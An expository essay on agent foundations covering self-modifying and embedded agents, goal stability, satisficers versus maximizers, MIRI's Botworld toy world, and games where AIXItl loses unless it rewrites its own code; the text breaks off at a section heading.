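# Agents that build, dismantle and rewrite other agents: goal stability and reflective consistency

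## What it means for an agent to build, dismantle or rewrite agents

Agent foundations is a field of theory that uses mostly mathematics and logic to study what it takes for a system to pursue a goal. Part of the field concerns agents that can act on themselves or other agents. For example, a robot's program is stored in a memory chip, which both that robot and others nearby can physically reach. An agent with this kind of access may change its own program, copy itself, take another agent apart or load new code into it. Classical decision theory offers little on such acts because it treats the agent as something no action can alter.

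In the 1940s John von Neumann designed a self-reproducing automaton on a grid of cells, each of which takes one of 29 states. It has a coded description of itself, a constructor that builds whatever a description specifies, and a copier that duplicates the description so that the offspring can reproduce in turn. The automaton has no goal that could change as it reproduces. Goals entered the discussion in the 2000s, with the first arguments about self-modifying agents. Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility, and Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent will protect its goal.

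### A robot that collects boxes

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives exact terms for describing an agent, such as a warehouse robot that brings boxes to a shelf. At each time step, the robot takes an action (drive, lift, put down) and then receives a percept, which is whatever its camera and sensors register. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. For example, the robot might lift a box if the last picture shows one within reach, and otherwise drive on.

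A *utility function* is the formal version of a goal. It gives each history a number, with higher numbers for histories the agent wants more. Suppose the robot's function gives 1 at a step in which a box reaches the shelf and 0 at any other step. Everitt and colleagues multiply the number at each step *t* by γ^(*t*−1), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and add up the results. With γ = 0.9, boxes at steps 1 and 3 give 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and boxes at steps 1 and 2 give 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The robot also has a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the next percept given the history and the action. It can use its utility function and belief to calculate the expected utility of a plan.

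Everitt and colleagues identify an agent with its policy. For questions about successors, it helps to split the policy into a goal and a way of deciding, and to call any system that chooses actions according to both an *agent*. Two robots can share the goal of counting boxes and still behave differently, because one looks for the best plan and the other takes the first plan that is good enough.

To let the robot change itself, Everitt and colleagues enlarge the action. It becomes a pair,

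$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \pi_{t+1}),$$

where the first part moves the arms and wheels and the second names the policy that will choose the next action. A robot that leaves itself alone has picked the pair whose second part is its present policy. So in this model the robot never declines to choose who acts next. When it merely lifts a box, it has also appointed itself.

A robot that learns where the boxes usually are will act differently next week, but it has not necessarily modified itself. It may be following one policy throughout, since a policy takes the whole history into account. An accident, however, can count as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its later policy just as a software patch would. The model also limits the robot to choosing among policies that have names, such as those that some computer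 program computes. If every policy were available as an action, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself, which set theory rules out.

### Four powers

Suppose a warehouse has two robots. Robot A runs a box-collecting program *p*, and robot B runs a stone-collecting program *q*. A has four powers, which it can use on its own program or B's.

| What A does | What runs afterwards |
|---|---|
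| Changes its own code | A runs *p′*, B runs *q* |
| Copies itself | A runs *p*, B runs *q*, a new robot C runs *p* |
| Dismantles B | A runs *p* |
| Rewrites B | A runs *p*, B runs *p* or some other program |
| None of these | A runs *p*, B runs *q* |

Each row, including the bottom one, is a choice of which agents exist next. A can therefore compare all five by calculating how many boxes to expect from a warehouse in which those programs run. Suppose a robot running *p* brings in five boxes a day and there are enough boxes for every robot. Leaving B alone gives five. Dismantling B also gives five, plus whatever A can do with the parts. Rewriting B with *p* gives ten, and so does building C if the materials are already available. The calculation is the same whether the program that changes is A's or B's.

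A *successor* is any agent that acts later because an earlier agent built it, copied itself into it or rewrote itself to become it. Robot C is a successor of A, as are B once it runs *p* and A itself once it runs its new program *p′*. Dismantling an agent produces no successor, but it can end a line of them. The table lists only A's powers, but B may have the same four. If so, which agents exist tomorrow depends on what both robots do today, and A's goal may disappear from the warehouse without A approving any change.

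### The Cartesian boundary

Many formal models exclude most of this at the outset because they assume that agent and world interact only through fixed channels, with percepts coming in and actions going out. This assumption is called the *Cartesian boundary*, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* gives two events that violate it: eating a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the eater's thinking as well as what the eater sees, and dropping an anvil on one's own head. In a Cartesian model, the anvil could only produce percepts, the sight of an anvil and perhaps a pain signal. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, points out that a real anvil smashes the hardware, so no percepts follow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives the subtler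 example of heat that causes errors in the agent's memory.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. An *embedded agent* like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these four features are interconnected. For example, a warehouse much larger than a robot has room for a copy of the robot, and once a copy exists, it is unclear which movements in the warehouse are the robot's output.

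The best-known theory of agents like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can carry out that calculation, so AIXI is not computable, although every environment it considers is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes what happens when two such agents meet. Each AIXI is part of the other's environment, and an environment containing an AIXI is outside the class that AIXI considers. The usual theorems about how well a Bayesian agent does assume that the true environment is in that class, so they no longer apply.

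Several theorists have tried to model the agent as part of the world. In Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but questions whether a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. It is more favourable to reflective AIXI, which consults an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by answering at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that agents built on such oracles still need unlimited processing power, which Emmy does not have.

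The model of Everitt and colleagues falls between Alexei and Emmy. Their robot can rewrite itself, but only through its own actions. They also assume *modification-independence*, meaning that the world's responses and the utility function depend on what the agent does and not on which code it runs. In this model, robot A can alter B freely because B is part of the environment, but neither B nor a physical effect such as heat can alter A's program.

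Without the boundary, an embedded agent's future self is "just another part of the environment", as Demski and Garrabrant write, and they see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this idea to define trust. It divides an agent into agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision at a single time. One agent-moment *trusts* another if it does not prefer to modify the other when it has the opportunity. The two may be robot A on Monday and robot A on Tuesday, or they may be A and B. Trust is always relative to a stated range of modifications. For example, A may have no reason to change B's program but a very good reason to change B's battery.

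### Consistent, stable, and the case of the satisficer

*Goal stability* means that an agent's later versions and successors pursue the original agent's goal. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of building a successor that makes decisions the same way it does. Here, an agent "approves" of a plan if its way of deciding permits that plan. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent *reflectively stable* in some respect if, when it has the choice, it builds only successors that are like itself in that respect.

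The standard example of stability is a machine whose utility function counts only paperclips. It builds only other paperclip maximizers, since a successor with another goal would ordinarily make fewer paperclips. Some agents lack even reflective consistency. Demski and colleagues give the example of causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. In certain problems with an accurate predictor, this rule recommends switching to a different one.

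A *satisficer* is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Suppose the box robot accepts any plan from which it expects at least 10 boxes. It would approve building a second robot with the same rule, which should bring in 12, so it is reflectively consistent. But it would also approve building a *maximizer*, a robot that always takes the plan with the highest expected number of boxes. The maximizer should bring in 50. Because the satisficer would approve a robot with a different rule, it is not reflectively stable. A maximizer choosing between the same two plans would build another maximizer.

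A third design might collect stones but knock 11 boxes onto the shelf in the process. The satisficer would approve this design too, because 11 boxes meet its threshold. The threshold protects only the number of boxes, not the satisficer's goal or its way of deciding.

None of this determines which of the approved plans the satisficer will carry out. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong made the stronger claim that a self-improving satisficer has a standing incentive to become a maximizer. A maximizer can expect at least as much utility (unless other agents punish maximizers as such), so becoming one is often the easiest way to reach the threshold. A reader of his post supplied a case in which it is the only way. Sally, whose target is 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered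 9, and if she turns that down she gets 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which misses the target. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximizer, because she would then hold out for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

Other readers found two ways to remove Sally's reason to rewrite herself. If she picks a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time, she can plan to refuse the 9, though she then acts just as a maximizer would. Or one can build the ceiling into her utility function, so that 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9. Both versions of Sally then expect 8.5, and she gains nothing from the rewrite. Armstrong answered that an agent of this second kind already maximizes a bounded utility function, and he and his critic eventually agreed that they had been arguing about the word "satisficer". I think that is right,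 or nearly so, but it doesn't refute the modest claim that an agent with only a threshold on expected utility can approve of successors that decide quite differently from it.

Stability also doesn't show that a goal is good. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes cases in which agents with rival properties each choose to keep their own. A box maximizer and a stone maximizer are both stable in this way, so proving that an agent's goal will persist doesn't establish which goal it started with.

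### Two questions, and what could answer them

When agents can build, dismantle and rewrite agents, whether the goal survives is a separate question from whether the way of deciding survives. When the satisficer builds a box maximizer, for example, the goal survives but the way of deciding does not. Behaviour alone may not reveal which of the two has changed. Everitt and colleagues observe that, at least where self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for some utility function, namely the one that gives full utility exactly when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. An observer who sees a robot start to act differently can therefore describe the change as a new goal or as a new way of deciding, and has to look at the design to find out more.

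Researchers have used different kinds of evidence to study these questions. A fully specified toy world such as Botworld, a grid on which robots inspect, destroy and build robots, can show that these acts can follow exact rules, but not how much they matter elsewhere. A single game in Botworld can prove that there is a prize no program can win without modifying itself. Theorems about goals apply to all agents that meet their assumptions and no others, so it matters whether an assumption such as modification-independence holds. Results about several agents test whether the conclusions still hold when there are copies and neighbours with powers of their own.

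Results about proof show what an agent can and cannot prove about a successor that reasons as it does. Arguments about decision procedures can show whether a rule would recommend itself in a given problem, but people can still dispute whether the problem is fair. Experiments show how particular programs behaved under particular conditions, and another program may behave differently.

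## Botworld: a formal world where robots build and destroy robots

Botworld has exact rules for what the warehouse example with robots A and B leaves open: how A takes B apart, whether B can resist, and what happens to B's program afterwards. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein described it in a technical report, *Botworld 1.0*, which MIRI (2014) released on 10 April. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together in discrete steps, each according to its own contents and those of its neighbours. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, a cell is either on or off, whereas a Botworld cell can hold many robots, each with a computer inside.

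The report is also a working Haskell program, with the explanations written around the code. Soares (2014) published the code alone in *Illiterate Botworld*. Readers can check the code to see what would happen in a particular situation, such as two robots destroying each other in the same step.

### Squares, robots and commands

Each cell is either a wall or a square, and a square can hold any number of robots and items. The grid wraps around, so a robot that walks off the east side comes back on the west side unless a wall stops it.

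A robot has a frame, a processor, a set of registers and an inventory of the items it carries. The frame has a colour and a strength that limits the total weight the robot can carry. The registers are numbered memory slots, each with a size limit. Together with the processor, they form a *register machine*, a simple computer. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 the input and register 2 the output, and any others are for storage. The processor's speed is the number of instructions it can execute in each step of the grid.

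An item is cargo, a shield or a loose robot part (a frame, processor or register). Cargo has a type and a weight. A frame weighs 100, while shields, processors and registers each weigh 1, so a robot with a strength of 50 can carry many processors but can't carry a frame.

In every step each robot can give one of seven commands.

| Command | Effect | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The robot goes to one of the eight neighbouring squares | A wall |
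| Lift | It picks up an item from the floor of its square | Too much weight, or another robot reaching for the same item |
| Drop | It puts an item from its inventory on the floor | Nothing, if it has the item |
| Inspect | It reads the processor and registers of a robot in its square | The target's shields, or the target's departure |
| Destroy | It breaks a robot in its square into parts | The target's shields, or the target's departure |
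| Build | It assembles a robot from parts on the floor and fills the new robot's registers | A wrong set of parts, or another robot reaching for one of them |
| Pass | None | Nothing |

Build requires exactly one frame, exactly one processor and any number of registers. All of these parts must be on the floor of the builder's square, so a robot carrying parts in its inventory has to drop them first. When two robots try to take the same item, neither gets it.

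### One step of the grid

The program updates every square in the same order:

1. Read the command in each robot's output register and blank that register.
2. Compare the commands, to find out which lifts and builds conflict and which attacks succeed.
3. Update the items on the floor, and add the robots that arrive from neighbouring squares or that a Build command has created.
4. Write a record of these events into each robot's input register.
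5. Remove the robots that have left the square or that another robot has destroyed.
6. Run the machine of every remaining robot, which should leave the next command in its output register.

Version 1.1 of the code, which Soares introduced in *Exploring Botworld*, splits the step into an environment phase and a computation phase so that a user can stop between them and look at the squares.

The record in the input register lists the robots in the square with their frames and inventories, what each of them did, and the items on the floor. A robot can therefore count a neighbour's shields before it attacks, but it has to inspect the neighbour to see its processor or registers. The record does not include the robot's position on the grid or the value of any item. If a robot needs these facts, its programmer has to store them in its memory.

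All commands in a square take effect at the same time, so if two robots destroy each other, both fall apart. A robot's command takes effect even if another robot destroys it in the same step, which matters for successors.

### Shields and flight

Botworld counts both Inspect and Destroy as attacks. Let *a* be the number of attacks on a robot in one step, and *s* the number of shields in its inventory when the step begins. If the robot stays in its square, the attacks succeed exactly when

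$$a > s.$$

A robot with one shield withstands a single attack. If two robots attack it in the same step, both attacks succeed, because shields stop either all the attacks in a step or none of them. Each attack on a robot that stays put also uses up one shield, if any remain, so a failed attack makes later attacks easier.

Soares used this rule to build a version of the Stag Hunt, a classic game about cooperation. Two players each have a robot with just enough time to attack one other robot, take its item and get home. Two "hare" robots each carry one low-value item and no shield. A "stag" robot carries two high-value items and one shield, so the players can destroy it only by attacking in the same step.

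Moving to another square protects a robot better than any number of shields. The robot escapes every attack of that step and keeps its shields, though walking into a wall gives no protection. Other robots also cannot attack it in the step in which it arrives. A robot that moved in every step would be impossible to read or destroy, but it could never lift or build anything, because it has only one command per step.

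### From seven commands to four powers

No single command copies or rewrites a robot. To copy robot B, robot A inspects it, then builds a new robot from spare parts with the memory it read from B. To copy itself, A can skip the inspection, because its program has direct access to its own registers. To rewrite B, A has to destroy it and build a robot from the parts with a new memory, because no command writes into the registers of an intact robot.

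A robot can change its own program without issuing a command, because the program is stored in register 0 and can write to that register like any other. It has to do this to keep running. The machine language has only four instructions: blank a register, join the contents of two registers, split the contents of one, and copy one register to another if a third is blank. None of them jumps back to an earlier line, and the machine deletes each instruction from register 0 as it executes it. A program that ran to its end would leave register 0 blank and the robot idle for the rest of the game. To prevent this, the programmer stores a master copy of the program in another register and has the program copy it back into register 0. So Botworld robots rewrite themselves constantly, usually with the program they already had. The robot in Everitt and colleagues' model does much the same when it selects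 its current policy to choose the next action.

If register 0 comes to hold something that is not an instruction, or if the program tries to store more in a register than fits, the machine clears all of the robot's registers. The robot's body stays in its square with no program and no identifiable goal.

Hardware differs from software because no command changes an existing robot's processor, frame or number of registers. If A finds a faster processor, it can carry the processor around, but that won't make A faster. To use it, A has to put it on the floor beside a spare frame and spare registers and build a successor that runs A's program. Without a spare frame, A would need an ally to inspect it, destroy it and rebuild it around the new processor. A would then depend entirely on what the ally chose to write into the registers.

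Register size also limits what a robot can build. The builder's output register must hold the whole Build command, including the new robot's entire initial memory. Trying to write out a program that is too long causes the memory error that blanks the builder. If a spare register is too small, the new robot starts with that register blank.

### A robot rebuilds its rival

As before, A runs the box-collecting program *p* and B runs the stone-collecting program *q*. They are the only robots in their square, and nothing is on the floor. B has no shields and does not move, and A's input register is large enough to hold everything in B's memory.

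In step 1, A inspects B. At the end of the step, A's machine runs with *q* in its input register, and A's program writes a Destroy command. In step 2, B breaks up into its frame, its processor and its registers, which fall to the floor along with the stones it was carrying. A's program then writes a Build command that lists these parts and gives the contents for each register. In step 3, a new robot stands in the square with B's body, an empty inventory and the memory that A chose, while the stones remain on the floor. The new robot's machine runs at the end of that step, so it can act from step 4 on.

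If A loaded *p*, there are now two box collectors. A could instead have loaded *q* with a few changes, or loaded *q* unchanged, which would restore B without anything B had computed since the inspection. To load *p*, A did not need to read B and could have finished in two steps.

If B has one shield, A's inspection in step 1 fails and uses up the shield. A tries again in step 2, and the new robot appears in step 4, one step later than it would without the shield. The shield protects B less if A has an ally, C, in the square. Two attacks exceed one shield, so C can destroy B in the same step in which A inspects it, and A can build the new robot in the next step. Two attackers can therefore read and rebuild a shielded robot in two steps, one fewer than a single attacker needs for an unshielded robot.

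B can avoid being destroyed by moving after A inspects it. The record B receives at the end of step 1 includes the inspection, so if *q* contains a rule to leave after being inspected, B moves away in step 2 and A's Destroy command fails. A still has *q*, though, and can build a copy of B wherever it finds the parts.

B might also have the same plan as A. Then each reads the other in step 1 and destroys the other in step 2, which leaves two heaps of parts and no robot to assemble them. If the square instead contains spare parts from the start, B can command its own Build in step 2. A's attack and B's command both take effect, so A destroys B, but B's successor, a new robot running *q*, appears beside B's parts.

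### Lost programs and unreadable ones

When a robot is destroyed, its registers become blank, so A cannot destroy B first and study it afterwards. B's program *q* is lost unless someone read it earlier or another robot also runs it. An attacker therefore has to decide before it strikes whether to use a step reading its rival's program, which gives the rival a chance to leave. Soares and Fallenstein could have let the registers survive, as data often does on the hard disk of a smashed computer, and A could then have read *q* after destroying B.

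The size of a robot's input register also limits what it can learn by inspecting another robot. A register holds a tree of nested pairs, and its size is the number of pairs it can hold. The result of an inspection comes at the very end of the input, after the record of the square. If the input is too large for the register, the program cuts it from the end, so the inspection result is lost first.

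Suppose A's input register has room for 1,000 pairs and the record of the square takes up 200. The program never delivers part of a register, so if B's register 0 takes up 900, A receives the speed of B's processor and the number of B's registers but none of their contents. If B's register 0 takes up 500 and its register 1 takes up 400, A receives all of register 0 but not register 1 or anything after it. A can tell from the number of registers that something is missing. A crowded square has a longer record, which leaves less room for the contents of B's registers.

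Even when register 0 fits, A may get little from it, because it holds only the instructions that B has not yet executed. The master copy is in register 3 or higher, and B's input register, which contains B's own record of the square, lies between them. A small reader can therefore end up with only the last few lines of *q*. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent is smaller than its environment. Here, that means a small robot cannot take in a large one's code, even when the large one has no defences.

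### The score

Each player in a Botworld game has one or more home squares. When the game ends, the player's score is the total value of the items held by all the robots in those squares, whoever programmed them. If a player's own robot ends the game in the home square with a gem worth 10, and a rival's robot is in the same square with a stone worth 4, the player scores 14. A gem worth 50 on the floor of that square adds nothing, and neither does one held by a robot one square away.

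The goal therefore belongs to the player and lies outside any robot's code. A player typically writes one robot's initial memory and can do nothing more once the game begins. That robot need not survive. If A rebuilds a rival with *p* and is then destroyed, the player loses nothing as long as the new robot brings the gem home. A can also survive to the end and still fail the player, for instance by overwriting *p* with a program that never goes home. One can check whether a rewrite preserved the goal by comparing what the later robots do with what the player wanted, without deciding which of them is "really" A.

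A weakness of this comparison is that the score depends only on where the items end up, so a robot that returns home by accident scores as well as one that planned to. A high score shows only that the player achieved its goal in that game. To find out whether the successors pursue that goal, or decide as A did, one has to read their programs.

A rival's robot also counts toward a player's score if it stands in the right square, so a player can profit from what other robots decide to do, and those robots may inspect the player's robot before deciding. The Precommitment game, one of four that Soares added in version 1.1, depends on this. Modification-independence fails in such a game because another robot can read a robot's code and respond to it.

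### Purpose and objections

MIRI presented Botworld as a toy environment for studying self-modifying agents, and gave concreteness and ease of communication as its main benefits. Theories of embedded agents tend to be abstract, and flaws in a proposed design are easier to see in a game with specific rules. Many people asked Soares what they were supposed to do with Botworld, and he replied in *Exploring Botworld* that most of them weren't supposed to do anything with it. He and Fallenstein used it to put formal agent designs into awkward situations, such as having their source code read or being spread over several machines, and then to look for the smallest game in which a design failed. They had no plans to make it "more than an explanatory tool".

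The two designers also conceded that Botworld has a Cartesian boundary of its own, since its registers are basic objects not made of anything smaller. The important point to them was that other agents could break this boundary by reading or destroying a robot. They left out subtler effects of a real computer on its surroundings, such as waste heat, because they thought an agent could seldom use them. They tried to keep the rules simple enough for someone to implement Botworld inside a lower-level world such as the Game of Life, where a register would be a pattern of cells like everything else.

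Several readers thought even this was too elaborate, and compared it with Core War, a 1980s game in which short programs try to overwrite one another in a shared memory. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, a later forum post, describes Botworld as useful but "pretty complex" and proposes a world closer to Core War, a circular row of memory slots in which an agent is just a pointer to the instruction it will execute next. The post's author hoped that self-knowledge and building successors would emerge there as good strategies without special help from the laws of the world. Botworld's laws provide that help by letting robots build other robots with a single command, so if successors do well in the game, that is no evidence that they are easy to build.

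The simpler design has two problems, and Botworld avoids only the first. One reader of the Botworld announcement pointed out that nothing in Core War limits how far a program can reach. A short loop can alter a large part of the memory within moments, so studying an opponent is rarely worthwhile. A Botworld robot can affect only what is in its own square, which leaves time to read a neighbour and act on the result. The proposed world of memory slots also needs a score, and its author suggested money for the agents to collect. Another reader objected that this requires a fixed rule about where an agent ends and the rest of the memory begins, which the world was supposed to do without. The author agreed that it felt "fishy". Botworld makes the same rule explicit, since an item counts only if it is in some robot's inventory.

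Botworld's complexity makes its results harder to apply elsewhere. Each extra rule, such as the blanking of registers, is a choice that a result may depend on, so anyone applying the result to another setting has to check which rules it used.

The most interesting agents would analyse one another's programs and plan which successors to build, but one reader doubted that Botworld's tiny machines had enough computing power for automated theorem proving or complex planning. The sample game in MIRI's *Botworld* repository did little to dispel this doubt. It includes three kinds of robot, and another reader who looked through the code reported that, as far as he could tell, all three followed fixed scripts and did no reasoning.

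Soares and Fallenstein had partly foreseen this. Their report allows a game's author to replace the four-instruction language with something more convenient, because many robots would need to reason about Botworld's laws, and just writing those laws down in the original language is hard work. Soares also replied more broadly that Botworld was for understanding problems, not solving them directly. He expected most of the work to describe complex agents in simple games, and one can often work out on paper what such an agent would do. This seems a fair defence of Botworld as an aid to argument, but it means that the agents people care about most would appear in Botworld as descriptions, and their behaviour would rest on someone's reasoning about them. A later attempt to build one of these agents supports the complaint about effort. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, their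 slides on a machine-checked version of Botworld, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) judged a self-improving agent possible but more laborious than they had expected. They estimated that it would take 4 person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the tools.

A toy world is most useful for refuting general claims. One game in which the inspecting agent's input register is too small refutes the claim that an agent that can freely inspect another can always copy it, even if nothing like that game ever occurs outside Botworld. But the game provides no information about how common such failures are, because whoever wrote it chose the size of the register. An agent's success in Botworld is even weaker evidence, since Soares and Fallenstein themselves warned that a design that copes with everything in Botworld may well fail against difficulties that Botworld leaves out.

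## Games that a robot can win only by rewriting itself

In 2014 Soares used Botworld to challenge Hutter's claim that AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, outperforms every other program within certain limits of time and length. Soares wanted a game that a tiny program can win but AIXItl cannot, however large its computer and however long its training. He found one in which the winner has to change its own code.

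### AIXI and AIXItl

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and its environment as two machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, and the environment writes percepts on the other. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't access. Every percept includes a numerical reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

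AIXI does this without knowing its environment. Of the programs that might be its environment, it drops any that contradict the history so far, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. With two actions left, it calculates

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\,(r_1+r_2)\,\xi(e_1e_2\,\|\,a_1a_2).$$

Here the *a*'s are actions, the *e*'s are percepts, and the *r*'s are the rewards in those percepts. The last factor is the probability, averaged over all the weighted programs, that these actions lead to these percepts. Each sum averages over what the world might do, and each maximum picks AIXI's best action. The second maximum assumes that AIXI will still be there to choose the second action and will choose it the same way. The formula has no term for a case where a damaged AIXI, or a program AIXI wrote, makes the second choice instead.

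No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter designed a substitute, AIXItl, with a time limit *t* and a length limit *l*. He had already sketched the idea in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), which proposed running every program of length up to *l* for up to *t* steps in each cycle and using the best output. AIXItl chooses that output by comparing the programs' estimates of their own future reward, and it considers only programs proven not to overestimate it.

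Hutter called AIXItl "superior to any other time *t* and length *l* bounded algorithm". AIXItl itself exceeds the time limit, because each cycle takes on the order of *t*·2^*l* steps, or about 10^30 times the limit for programs of up to 100 bits. One reader of Soares's argument also pointed out that the claim covers only programs whose good performance has a formal proof. Soares's own objection was that the claim assumes an agent's work tapes are private, whereas in Botworld other robots can read a robot's memory.

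### The Precommitment game

The Precommitment game takes place on two squares and lasts five steps. The left square is the player's home, where items count towards the score. The player programs a robot called Rob, which starts at home with cargo worth 1 dollar. Rob's registers are large enough for an AIXItl. Another robot, Omega, starts in the right square with cargo worth 100 dollars and enough shields to stop Rob from destroying it in time.

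Omega runs a simple fixed program with four states. It will swap its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob has committed to the swap. Simulating an AIXItl would take Omega far too long, so it inspects Rob to check whether the first eight registers have a particular form. Registers 0, 1 and 2 are the program, input and output, as in every Botworld robot. The other five must contain the following.

| Register | Required contents |
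|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | The command to drop the first item in Rob's inventory |
| 5 | A wait loop that runs register 6 when it ends |
| 6 | Code that copies register 4 into the output register and then runs register 7 |
| 7 | A wait loop that runs any code Rob likes when it ends |

A wait loop repeats until the output register is blank, which means Botworld has collected the robot's last command. While it runs, Rob's machine can't do anything else, such as replace the command. Register 3 stays blank so that the machine's copy instruction, which depends on a blank register, always works.

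A robot in this state will drop its cargo in the next step, and Omega can tell without understanding the rest of the robot's code. The check rejects some robots that would have dropped their cargo, because their code has a different form. Soares accepted these mistakes because Omega only cares about avoiding a trade with a robot that will keep its cargo. Rob can store anything from register 8 onwards, including a complete copy of its old program to restore later.

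| Step | Rob | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves right, then puts its registers in order | Waits |
| 2 | Stays in the wait loop | Inspects Rob |
| 3 | Drops the 1-dollar cargo | Drops the 100-dollar cargo |
| 4 | Lifts the 100-dollar cargo | Lifts the 1-dollar cargo |
| 5 | Moves left | Has nothing left to do |

At the end of step 2, the first wait loop ends and register 6 puts the Drop command into the output register. Once Botworld has collected that command, the wait loop in register 7 ends and starts the code that lifts Omega's cargo and takes it home. The player scores 100. Soares released the game's code and a short winning program with *Exploring Botworld*.

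That program follows a fixed script written by someone who knew Omega's rule, so it shows only that winning is possible. Soares was interested in a program that could discover the rule itself, and AIXI is the standard model of an agent that learns about an unknown world. He therefore imagined AIXItl running on Rob's registers, receiving percepts through the input register and acting through the output register. Its reward is the player's score if Rob ends the game at home, and zero otherwise. It plays the game repeatedly and keeps its memory between rounds.

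AIXItl never earns more than 1 dollar a round because it chooses only the contents of register 2, and no command it can put there changes the memory of an intact robot. The code that calculates its choices is in the other registers and always copies the same program back into register 0. To pass Omega's check, Rob would have to spend a step running the wait loop instead of AIXItl. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because a full AIXI in Rob's body would also control only register 2.

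This can happen even if AIXItl's beliefs are correct. After enough rounds, it may correctly predict that Omega will inspect it and keep the cargo, whatever command AIXItl gives. It still misses the 100 dollars because the move that would earn them is not one of its possible actions.

### The HeatingUp game

Real situations rarely depend on the exact contents of eight registers. Soares therefore described a second game, HeatingUp, in which nobody reads any code.

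| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob gets 3, Omega gets 0 | 1 each |

Rob can exploit Omega only after a long computation, which heats Rob's hardware. Omega measures the temperature, then defects if Rob heats up and cooperates if Rob stays cool. Rob's best result is therefore 2, which it gets by cooperating without running that computation. AIXItl runs through its enormous list of programs in every cycle, even if it ends up cooperating, so it heats up, Omega defects, and both get 1. To do better, it would have to stop its own computation for a while, which is a change to its program. Botworld can't run this game because its designers left out waste heat. In both games, though, the world responds to the code an agent runs, which violates modification-independence.

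One reader suggested that Rob could compute hard in every round and still cooperate most of the time, so that its temperature would no longer reveal anything. Suppose Rob is always hot and cooperates with probability *p*. Omega's expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so if it cares only about its own payoff, it should cooperate whenever *p* is above ½. Rob's expected payoff is then 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*. With *p* = 0.6, this is 2.4, which is more than a cool Rob gets. The reader added that Omega might keep defecting to force Rob to play openly, even though this would lower its own payoff. In Soares's game, a hot Rob always gets 1. Soares replied that the Omega in his game follows its temperature rule quite visibly, and that an ideal agent should be able to win against it.

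### Is the comparison fair?

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) shows that once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. So no embedded agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. This refutes the claim that AIXItl is superior to all its competitors when it is physically part of the world, and it would refute the same claim about any other agent.

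In the Precommitment game, Omega trades with any robot that puts its registers in order, so it doesn't single out AIXItl. The robot can restore its old program two steps later. Soares relied on the intuition that a sufficiently rational agent should be able to do this, particularly as Rob may inspect Omega's code. But shields also block inspections, so if Omega has enough shields to survive, Rob would have to work out the rule from Omega's behaviour.

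Soares granted that an AIXItl outside Botworld could write a winning program for Rob. AIXItl fails only when it runs inside the game. Soares wanted to show this because any agent that people build will be inside the world.

A more serious objection concerns the connection between AIXItl and the robot. AIXItl produces strings of symbols that another component must turn into commands, and a bad component can defeat any program. If the component could not produce the command to move right, no amount of intelligence would get Rob to Omega's square. The reader who made this objection thought Soares had shown only what AIXItl is physically able to do, and wanted an argument about what it is intelligent enough to choose. The reader also noted that people can't turn their brains into a fixed list of commands by willpower or stop them from giving off heat. Soares answered that an ideal agent should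 win HeatingUp whether or not people can, and that AIXItl lacks the superiority claimed for it no matter how it is connected to the robot.

Given this objection, the Precommitment game shows only that one natural way of putting AIXItl into a robot leaves out an action that matters. It doesn't show whether AIXItl would use that action well if it were available.

### Giving AIXItl control of its own program

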